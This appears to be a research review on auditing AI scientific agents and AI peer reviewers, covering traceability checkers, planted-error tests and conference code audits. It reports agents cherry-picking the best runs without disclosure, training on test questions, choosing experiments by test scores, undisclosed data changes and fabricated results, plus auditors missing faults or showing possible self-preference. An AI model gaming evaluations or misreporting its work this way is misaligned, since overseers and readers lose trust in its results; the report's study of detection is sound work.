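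The team then ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the AI judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three traceability checks per paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that these mainly covered headline numbers.

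Some of the gap between agents may come from how clearly they label their files. The researchers rule this out because the checker certified about half of the supported numbers in their sample for both Sol and the other agents. But they chose the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each submission were certified, which would make the agents look similar in any case. The figure for Astra also comes from only four papers.

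### A judge that passed twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested whether another judge would reach the same integrity verdicts. They had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and checks. Opus passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Opus was more lenient on seven of them.

The original figure of 21 passes out of 135 therefore depends partly on the judge. Nobody has settled which judge was right on the disputed papers. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but with so few papers this could be chance. The main conclusion depends less on the judge, because even the more lenient one failed 18 of the 30 papers. Both judges also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents.

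### Picking the best of many similar runs

Checks on single numbers can easily miss selective reporting. Into the Unknown's AI judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks, but it was more prominent in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The comparison technique was a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

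The evidence of selection comes from Owen (2026), the longer report of the same title that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

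Reporting only the best of several runs can make random variation look like an impressive gain. If ten runs of the same method differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is two points, an agent that reports its best run on every dataset will appear to gain about three points on average without having improved anything.

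### Agents misread their own experiments

Agents also make mistakes before they start writing. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) analysed the logs of 119 existing runs on three benchmarks. On one, agents tried to train a small language model faster than the current record, and on another, they tried to improve the design of a computer chip. The logs for these two benchmarks contain the measured result of each experiment, so the researchers could compare it with what the agent concluded at the time.

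Only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements on the training task, and 29% on the chip tasks, beat the best result so far. This is a strict test, because a change can help without setting a new best. Even so, the agents' judgments on the chip tasks were uninformative, since experiments on which the agent had expressed no opinion beat the previous best slightly more often, 31% of the time.

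On the training task, the problem was mostly noise. Rerunning the same configuration shifted the result more than most deliberate changes did, so agents often mistook luck for progress. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) started from an improvement that wasn't real.

An auditor who reads an agent's notes without checking the result files would repeat these mistakes. The notes are mostly wrong about which changes worked, even though they seem to be sincere accounts of progress and were written before there was a paper to embellish.

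### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is wrong

An agent can report every number accurately and still explain the result wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart, using Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter. In four of the 20 attempts with the main model and four of the eight with two other models, the agent got a result that looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed.

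Five of the agents also received background information that was partly misleading. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its own choice with physics that contradicted its data. The samples are too small to estimate a rate, but they show why tracing numbers is not enough, since every number in a paper with this kind of error could pass the claim-to-evidence checker. Eulig proposes testing agents in a setting where the standard method is known to fail, and scoring whether they notice the failure without a hint.

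Two longer case studies point to a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their paper. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 worth of model usage for each paper. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

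Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring problems. The agents:

- misjudged what counts as a publishable result;
- responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study;
- stuck with approaches that were not working;
- managed their time and budget badly;
- forgot explicit instructions as the run went on.

One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other had to design a detector for data that no longer resemble what a model was trained on. It tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. One of the human researchers called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The final paper reports the negative result, but only the log shows how early the agent stopped looking for alternatives.

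The researchers found no sign that the agents hid anything. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, and wrote a script that reproduced all the results. In five cases, a subagent (a helper that the main agent started) invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught the problem before the final draft. Before the experiment, seven of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would cherry-pick their results.

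This seems to conflict with Into the Unknown, where the same model, Opus 4.8, failed on integrity in all 15 papers. But the studies set different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or distorted evidence to support a more attractive conclusion, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch with its records, including careless ones. The shadow evaluations also told the main agent to double-check its subagents, which may have prevented some errors. The shadow evaluations are weak evidence about how common honest reporting is, because they covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

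### Error, carelessness and intent

Suppose the kidney agent's files contain a p-value of 0.09 for the 30-day analysis and 0.03 for the seven-day one, and the agent's report gives 0.03 for 30 days. The files prove that the report is wrong. Three different stories could explain it:

- *Error*: the agent opened the results table to check the number and read the wrong row.
- *Carelessness*: the agent wrote the sentence without reopening the table, although its instructions were to trace every number.
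- *Intent*: the agent read 0.09, recognised that it would weaken the paper, and wrote 0.03 instead.

The result files are identical whether the agent reported a false value through carelessness, error or intent. Reviewers can often use a time-ordered log to distinguish carelessness from the other two, because it records the commands that opened each file. Distinguishing error from intent is harder, because it requires evidence that the agent had registered the true value and reported the false one anyway.

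The order of an agent's actions sometimes comes close to providing this. Shi and colleagues found that two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, repeatedly tested the language model they were training, looked at which test questions it got wrong, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested it again. Such examples accounted for 22 of the two models' 24 rule violations. An accident might put one test question into the training data, but it would not produce this sequence repeatedly. The agent had the forbidden information and used it, whether or not it internally represented this as cheating.

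The researchers compared part of this analysis with one benchmark's published audits. Their method flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the record didn't include the script that made the training data. It also flagged at least 12 runs that the auditors had not, partly because it counted more things as violations, such as repeating a run and keeping the best result.

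An agent's written reasoning is less dependable evidence. In the InnovationEval transcripts, agents showed that they knew they were selecting results, which rules out simple ignorance. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models' stated reasoning did not match the process that produced their answers. Some logs also leave out the reasoning, and an auditor cannot conclude that an agent had no motive just because it never wrote one down.

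Careless copying should make the agent's method look better in some cases and worse in others, so misattributions that nearly always make it look better would suggest a bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not count how often the errors went each way, but they have released their labels, so somebody else could. Even a clear bias would not prove intent, because an agent may check unfavorable numbers more carefully than favorable ones, as people do.

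Some patterns would show up only if researchers compared many runs. Suppose an agent leaves half of the robustness checks unfinished in one kind of study but only a third in comparable studies, and doesn't disclose the difference. In the log of a single study, the unfinished checks would look like an ordinary failure. Comparing many matched studies would reveal the gap, but the reason for it would still be uncertain.

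## How much reviewers catch at each level of access

The researchers who audited AI agents in 2026 had the agents' files, but most reviewers have only the report. Experimenters measure what reviewers miss by planting known errors in papers or analyses and counting how many the reviewers find. This detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who objects to everything will find every error.

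### Checking the arithmetic in a report

A reader can find some errors using only the printed numbers. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value, and the first two determine the third. The program Statcheck recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch. For example, a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.036, so a paper that prints p = 0.01 contains a mistake. Statcheck only works on results in the American Psychological Association's strict format. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, tried to overcome this limit by having AI extract the numbers.

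The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible at all. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, illustrate it with an invented experiment in which students rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The 28 students in one group have a reported mean of 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number too:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of answers: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
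2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146.
3. Divide each by 28. The results round to 5.18 and 5.21.

No set of 28 answers can have a mean of 5.19, so the report contains an error.

The test works on means with two decimal places when there are fewer than 100 answers. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of random typing errors. With 75 answers, it would catch 25%. For percentages with one decimal place, the test works on samples of up to 1,000.

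Statcheck would have passed the pig experiment, because the experiment's t-statistic and p-value agree. The t-statistic also follows from the two groups' means, although both means are impossible. Brown and Heathers regard such a perfect match as a warning sign, since somebody may have typed invented means into an online calculator.

A failed test can also have an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 students skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, which gives a mean of 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test is valid only if the data are whole numbers and the reader knows the true sample size.

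Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Just over half of those (36) had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They requested the data for 21 articles and received them for nine. All nine articles contained at least one real reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections.

Many errors of this kind matter little. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a chi-square statistic printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07, which is unlikely to affect anything else in the paper. But the same error in a relative risk could mislead a later policy analysis.

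With 48,212 patients, the kidney study is far too large for GRIM, but a reviewer could still check that its figures are consistent with each other. A 21% higher risk with p = 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 44%, so a very different interval in the report would reveal a mistake. However, an agent that copies all its figures correctly from one run will pass this check, whichever of the 40 runs it chose.

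### Human reviewers and planted errors

Human reviewers missed most planted errors in experiments that predate AI research agents. *Keep calm and carry on* describes one in which researchers took three articles that a journal had accepted and added nine major and five minor errors. They sent the articles to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and 418 to 522 of them reviewed each one. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

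*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials of reviewer performance. In one, short training courses improved reviewers' performance only modestly. In the other, the 203 participants caught about a third of the ten serious errors, and 68% missed conclusions that did not follow from the results.

These averages may understate how many errors reviewers can catch, because a referee who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for the other seven. Still, a careful reader could have found the errors in the text.

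### AI reviewers that read the paper

AI reviewers now find most planted errors when they have the full text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

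| Test | Best single system | Errors it found | Errors found by all systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | 83% (six models) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | Not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | Not given |

These rates are much higher than the human ones, but the people and the models did not review the same papers, and the errors may have differed in difficulty. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he wrote harder ones. The experimenters also used AI models to decide whether a comment matched a planted error. Two of the teams tested their own products, Skepthical (Zubeldia's group) and OpenAIReview (Nguyen's university laboratory).

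Newer models still overlook problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra did best, but found every issue in only 46% of the papers. Together, the 11 models tested found 90% of the issues. On average, the models found half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the claims that went beyond what the mathematics supported.

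The instructions can matter as much as the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools found 61%. It also wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check numbers, compared with none for the short request.

Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never opened the cited papers, although it could have downloaded them. It found only 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, retrieval gave no clear advantage.

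Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the details of its preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and a statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged the possibility that the authors had measured something else. Of all the planted errors in these tests, this one most resembles the 39 missing kidney analyses. Reviewers in the persona experiment similarly passed most of the analyses that had reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

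AI reviewers can also fail when they are given too much text at once. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd sentences in academic papers. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of them when it received one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. With large batches, it also reported absurdities that were in none of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and did not disclose that it had failed to process everything. Gemini 3.0 Pro is no longer a leading model, but anyone who screens papers in bulk should test for this problem.

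### Result files and automatic tracing

If reviewers have the agent's result files, a program can check whether each number in the report matches its source. The claim-to-evidence checker has to guess the source from nearby words. CrossAudit, an auditing tool, avoids this by requiring the agent to name the file and quote the line behind each number. Zhaohe Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested how much this requirement catches.

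Dong started with 74 small scientific programs that had passed their tests. He packaged each one with a log, a results file and a short report, then made a faulty copy of every package. In 49 of the copies, the report, results file and log were inconsistent. In the other 25, he fabricated a result, either by making it 1,000 times too large or by changing it by 5%, and wrote the same wrong number in all three places.

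The tracing program flagged all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 fabrications. It only checks whether the files agree, so it could not catch the fabrications and would also miss the mix-up of creatinine units in the kidney study.

A model auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. It found the real fault in 21 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report had 1,000. Its other two flags rested on faulty calculations. The programs were small enough for this approach, but no auditor could work out a regression on 48,212 patients without running the code.

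Dong also reran the programs but missed four of the faults that way. In those four, the correct values were so close to zero that the wrong ones fell within the margin he allowed for rounding.

The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 sound packages. Dong read all 12 objections and found that eight were correct, because he had accidentally introduced defects when he built the packages. The other four were the auditor's mistakes. If he had not read the objections, he would have reported a false-alarm rate of 16% instead of about 5%.

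### Code and data

Auditors raise many more false alarms when they read scientific code. Dong tested this with programs that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 had written to carry out single steps of larger research problems. Of these programs, 81 failed tests written by scientists and 150 passed. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times without seeing the tests, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading produced a serious objection.

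| Task described to the auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 88% | 69% |
| The single step, with the problem as background | 73% | 36% |

The programs were identical in both rows. With the first description, the auditor sometimes objected that a program did not solve the whole problem, although the program was only supposed to do one step. An auditor of the kidney study could make the same mistake if somebody gave it the data-cleaning script and told it the task was to estimate the drug's effect.

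Reading the code eight times also increased both rates. With the second description, a single reading flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. These figures depend on the benchmark's tests being right, and another team's audit found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct programs. Some of the auditor's apparent mistakes may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

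For data, fixed rules and a model together caught more faulty tables than either did alone. Dong took 280 small tables of physical measurements and gave half of them a fault, such as duplicated rows, swapped columns or values in mixed units. A program of fixed rules, written from the tables' documentation, caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables and flagged no sound ones. The model auditor caught 65 and flagged four sound ones. Together they caught 112.

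The model was most useful for finding mixed units and swapped columns, which requires some understanding of what the numbers mean. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. The average was in ångströms, a unit 100 times as large. The creatinine error is the same kind of mistake, so an auditor with the hospital records might notice it. But the model caught none of the duplicated rows or shuffled outcomes, which a reader can find only by comparing many rows, and these tables had only 120 rows each.

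### What reading the code added to real reviews

Planted errors may not resemble the problems in real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' referees and some from AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open the supplementary files and the submitted code, which 74% of the papers had.

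A criticism counted as fully useful if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. By this standard, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful, compared with 48% for the referee the scientists rated best on each paper and 36% for the one they rated worst. The other two AI reviewers scored 53% and 50%, not clearly different from the best referee. However, an average of 92% of the best referees' criticisms were correct, compared with 82–86% for the AI reviewers.

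In 28 comments, the scientists praised an AI reviewer for inspecting the code. The AI reviewers had found bugs, leaks of test data into training, and methods that differed from the paper's description. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers could not tell which version of the calculation the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who judged the review was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes time.

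This is good evidence that reading code reveals problems that referees usually miss, but it doesn't show how many. Kim and colleagues did not run the same AI reviewers without the code, and nobody knows how many errors the 82 papers contained. The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms per paper, so they may have left out some problems they found.

The AI reviewers also had more to keep track of when they were given more files. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way agents summarise what they have read when they run out of room for more text.

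### Run logs and the hidden choices of AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) directly tested how much logs and code help in detecting bad practices. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They first checked the systems for four bad practices, then tested whether an AI auditor could detect them.

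The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The system must develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could set a separate trap for each bad practice.

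**Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The prompt gave the best known score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked easy datasets more often when it could see the scores (47% of its choices) than when it could not (18%).

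To test whether the systems trained on the test data, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method should not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test labels during training. But in two of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, without disclosing this in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in five of 20 runs and reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of them. Its papers also sometimes left out what it had done to the data.

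**Reporting the more flattering metric.** The researchers defined two equally valid accuracy metrics and arranged the data so that one would look better. They found no sign that either system picked the more favourable one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the metrics in the prompt. It always reported only the shape-based metric when that was listed first, but usually reported both when the colour-based one came first. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both metrics with others.

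**Selecting on test results.** In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and use test data only for a final check. Both systems score their finished experiments automatically to decide which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this scoring step five experiments, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They then reversed only the test results, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before.

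| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, before and after | The AI Scientist v2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82% → 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% → 10% | 0% → 49% |

Both systems therefore selected experiments partly on test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did this to a much greater extent. A reader of the final paper would see a high test score but could not tell that the system had used it to choose the experiment.

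For the audit, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each bad practice, half with it and half without. When the systems had rarely or never shown a bad practice on their own, the researchers inserted it by editing the code and logs. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs, and code.

| Practice | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | Logs and code added: caught | Logs and code added: false alarms |
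|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting on test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. It also caught twice as many cases of selection with almost no increase in false alarms, which is especially relevant to the kidney study.

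The auditor had an easier job than a real reviewer would, because its instructions named the practice to look for and explained how to recognise it. The published comparison also adds the logs and the code at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. For a case like the kidney study, the log should matter more than the code, because a final script may contain no trace of the 39 other runs.

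The research systems and the auditor date from 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models. A stronger auditor might well do better than 74% with the logs. But selection remains a problem, since newer agents in Epoch AI's 2026 evaluation also submitted the best of many nearly identical runs and barely mentioned it.

### Are AI auditors lenient towards their own work?

If the models that write and audit an analysis come from the same company, the auditor may share the writer's blind spots or prefer its style. CrossAudit therefore requires an auditor from a different company, and Dong compared the two arrangements. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own scientific code, its detection rate for faulty programs was 47 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. Haiku also flagged fewer correct programs, 18% compared with Terra's 36% when the auditors had the narrower task description.

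That pattern could mean that Haiku favours its own work, but a weaker or less strict auditor would produce it too. A test on ordinary programming tasks shows how much strictness matters. When Dong counted only serious objections, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught a share of Haiku's faulty programs 26 percentage points lower than Terra did. When he counted objections of any kind, Sonnet caught 59% and Terra 35%. Sonnet often objected to the faulty programs but rarely rated its objections serious enough to block them.

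All the programs came from one model, so Dong could not test whether Terra is equally lenient towards OpenAI's code. He describes the results as comparisons between auditing set-ups, not as proof of self-preference. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient when it judged papers by Anthropic's agents, but it is similarly unclear whether this was self-preference.

Using several companies' models does not guarantee independent opinions either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families made so many of the same errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human referees.

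This is compatible with the gains from pooling in the planted-error tests, because a second model can catch errors that the first missed even if the two mostly agree. But if nine models all approve the kidney report, a reviewer should not count that as nine separate confirmations, because they may all have missed the same error.

### The cost of false alarms

Somebody has to investigate every objection, and a mistaken one may force authors to defend sound work. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Their most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial criticisms.

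A criticism counted as a false alarm can still be factually correct. The scientists in the *Nature* study most often complained that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Outsiders still cannot reproduce the analysis, so this false alarm is partly a disagreement about what a field should require.

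Published false-alarm rates also measure different things. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's objections that are clearly wrong, which is below 10% for most systems. For Skepthical on the machine-learning papers, four of 99 objections (4%) were wrong. But there were only 15 papers, so if each wrong objection was about a different paper, more than a quarter of the papers would have received one. The rate also varied greatly by subject, and across the leading systems, 67% of the objections to the mathematics in those papers were wrong.

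Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-run studies selected their results after seeing them. At the rates that Luo and colleagues measured with logs and code, an auditor would catch 67 and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flags would be correct. If half of the studies had the problem, 71% of the flags would be correct. Luo and colleagues tested equal numbers of sound and faulty projects, so a journal cannot work out from their 74% accuracy alone how many of the researchers it accuses would be innocent.

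## Audits that journals, conferences and laboratories have tried

In 2026, Yukun Dong and colleagues used an AI auditor to examine 36 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference STAI-X. The audit took place before publication and included steps for checking the AI's objections and letting authors answer them. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

### How the STAI-X audit worked

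1. The authors filled in a checklist with one row for each experimental table or figure in the main text. They gave the script, the command, the expected output and running time, and how closely a rerun should match. They also declared whether their files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any gap.
2. An AI agent running GPT-5.5 took each table or figure in turn. It compared the code with the paper and ran what it could within 30 minutes. A second agent went over the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
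3. Human reviewers compared redrawn plots with the published ones, and approved each request before it went to the authors.
4. The authors replied and could revise their files. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol checked the replies and the new code, and human reviewers decided whether to close the issue.

The agent worked on a copy of the code and saved every command with its raw output, so authors and reviewers could trace each objection to its source. These records were in private repositories, so readers of the proceedings mostly have to rely on the outcome.

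### Why most failed runs needed no action

The audit covered 74 figures and 59 tables.

| | No action needed | Authors needed to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Run succeeded | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Total | 113 | 20 | 133 |

A run counted as failed if it produced no new numbers or plot. Runs often failed because of the audit's own limits on time and computing. The agent noted that a full reproduction would take too much of either for 68 of the 133 results. (This is a different set from the 68 in the table, since six of these results needed action.) Authors who had already warned that an experiment takes days or that the data are private had nothing to fix.

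Dong and colleagues record the evidence on each result as S = (E, F, M). E is whether the code produced output, F lists the problems found, and M is how the output compares with the paper. Whether to contact the authors is a separate decision:

A = q(S, D, B, P)

D is what the authors declared, B is the audit's budget and P is the conference's policy. The rule q is a set of instructions for the agent, not a numerical formula. In one case, the authors had disclosed that the code ran only as a demonstration for a single city, so the agent made no request. In another, the full experiment would have taken five hours, far beyond the limit, but the agent noticed that the core code was missing and asked for it.

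The three successful runs that needed action gave output that was incomplete or did not match the paper. In an invented example from the study, a paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The script runs without trouble but returns 0.64 and 0.36 because it leaves out a final square root.

Under these rules, the kidney study could pass with its main result unchecked. The hospital group would declare that its records are private and supply a demonstration with invented patients. The agent would run the demonstration, record that it could not verify p = 0.03, and have no corrections to request from the authors.

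### What it took to close the 20 issues

The 20 issues came from ten papers. Missing code was involved in 14 of them, nine in a single submission. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue, but on different grounds:

| Reason for closing | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the code successfully | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code, without fully reproducing the result | 6 |
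| A human reviewer overruled the agent | 2 |
| The authors explained further and a reviewer checked | 3 |

In one of the two cases where a reviewer overruled it, the agent had reported a missing calculation that was in another file.

To see how much the checklist mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of these ten papers three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. The agent asked for action in 58% of its assessments with the answers and 72% without them. The answers probably prevented some pointless requests, but they could also cause the agent to miss a problem. For one table, the authors told the agent to assemble the numbers from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did so. An agent with the blank form went back to the code that generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the paper's.

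This is a serious weakness if an author has something to hide, because the author chooses what the auditor checks first. A conference could reduce the risk by running a second audit without the checklist, but it would then have to handle more unnecessary requests.

The repeated audits took a median of 40 minutes per paper. Their verdicts varied somewhat, with 22, 25 and 21 results needing action in the three runs with the checklist. The evidence also comes from one small conference. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford presentation, points out that AI has reviewed papers across whole conferences, but experiments have not been rerun on that scale. The AAAI conference, for example, gave 22,977 papers an extra AI review.

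### Optional badges at MLSys

MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, also used an agent in 2026, but under rules that make the outcome harder to interpret. Its *Call for Artifact Evaluations* invited researchers with accepted papers to submit their code and data to a separate committee. The committee could award badges for materials that were available, that worked and that reproduced the results. Taking part was optional and had no effect on acceptance.

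As at STAI-X, authors fixed or explained the problems the agent found, and the agent then checked their responses. Dong and colleagues report that for some papers the agent read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the training. This saves a great deal of computing, but readers have to trust that the logs are genuine and complete.

A badge for reproduced results is good evidence that somebody outside the team obtained them, but a missing badge means little, because readers cannot tell whether the authors never applied or their code failed. The same problem arises in Dye's model of companies that stay silent. At STAI-X, every paper in the proceedings had to get through the audit, so readers do not face this ambiguity.

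A badge does not guarantee that the next person can run the code. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that success often depends more on reviewers' improvised debugging than on the authors' instructions. Agents can now do some of this work cheaply. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) reports tests in which an agent of the same name produced working reproduction scripts for 44 of 60 tasks, at an average of $0.45 and 48 minutes each. The tests also uncovered 20 new errors. The agent checks whether a script calculates its results or merely copies stored values, a fault found in other reproduction agents.

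### Data editors, CODECHECK and cascad

Many leading economics and political science journals employ a data editor, whose team runs the authors' code before publication and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures. The authors correct their files or the paper where the two differ. Dong and colleagues describe a similar review at the statistics journal JASA, in which authors state which figures and tables their code reproduces and what restricts access to the data.

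Readers of such a journal can reasonably expect the posted code to produce the published numbers, but the code may still be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of papers from journals, most of which had data editors.

CODECHECK, founded by Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen, offers a similar check to journals that have no data editor. Someone who is not an author runs the code and publishes a certificate listing the outputs they regenerated. The certificate covers whether the computation runs and what it produces, but not whether the method was appropriate.

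Neither arrangement helps much if nobody outside the project is allowed to see the data. The French certification agency cascad was set up partly for this situation, and Christophe Pérignon and colleagues described its procedure for confidential data in *Science* in 2019. France has a secure centre, CASD, where approved researchers can analyse confidential records remotely but cannot take them away. A cascad reviewer gets access to the same data, runs the authors' code inside the centre and compares the results with those in the paper. The journal receives a certificate, and its referees never see the records.

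In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and colleagues report the agency's reruns of more than 1,000 results from 168 research teams, who had all worked from the same raw data. The code returned exactly the same result only 52% of the time. The teams also overestimated how reproducible their own work was, so an author's assurance is a poor substitute for running the code.

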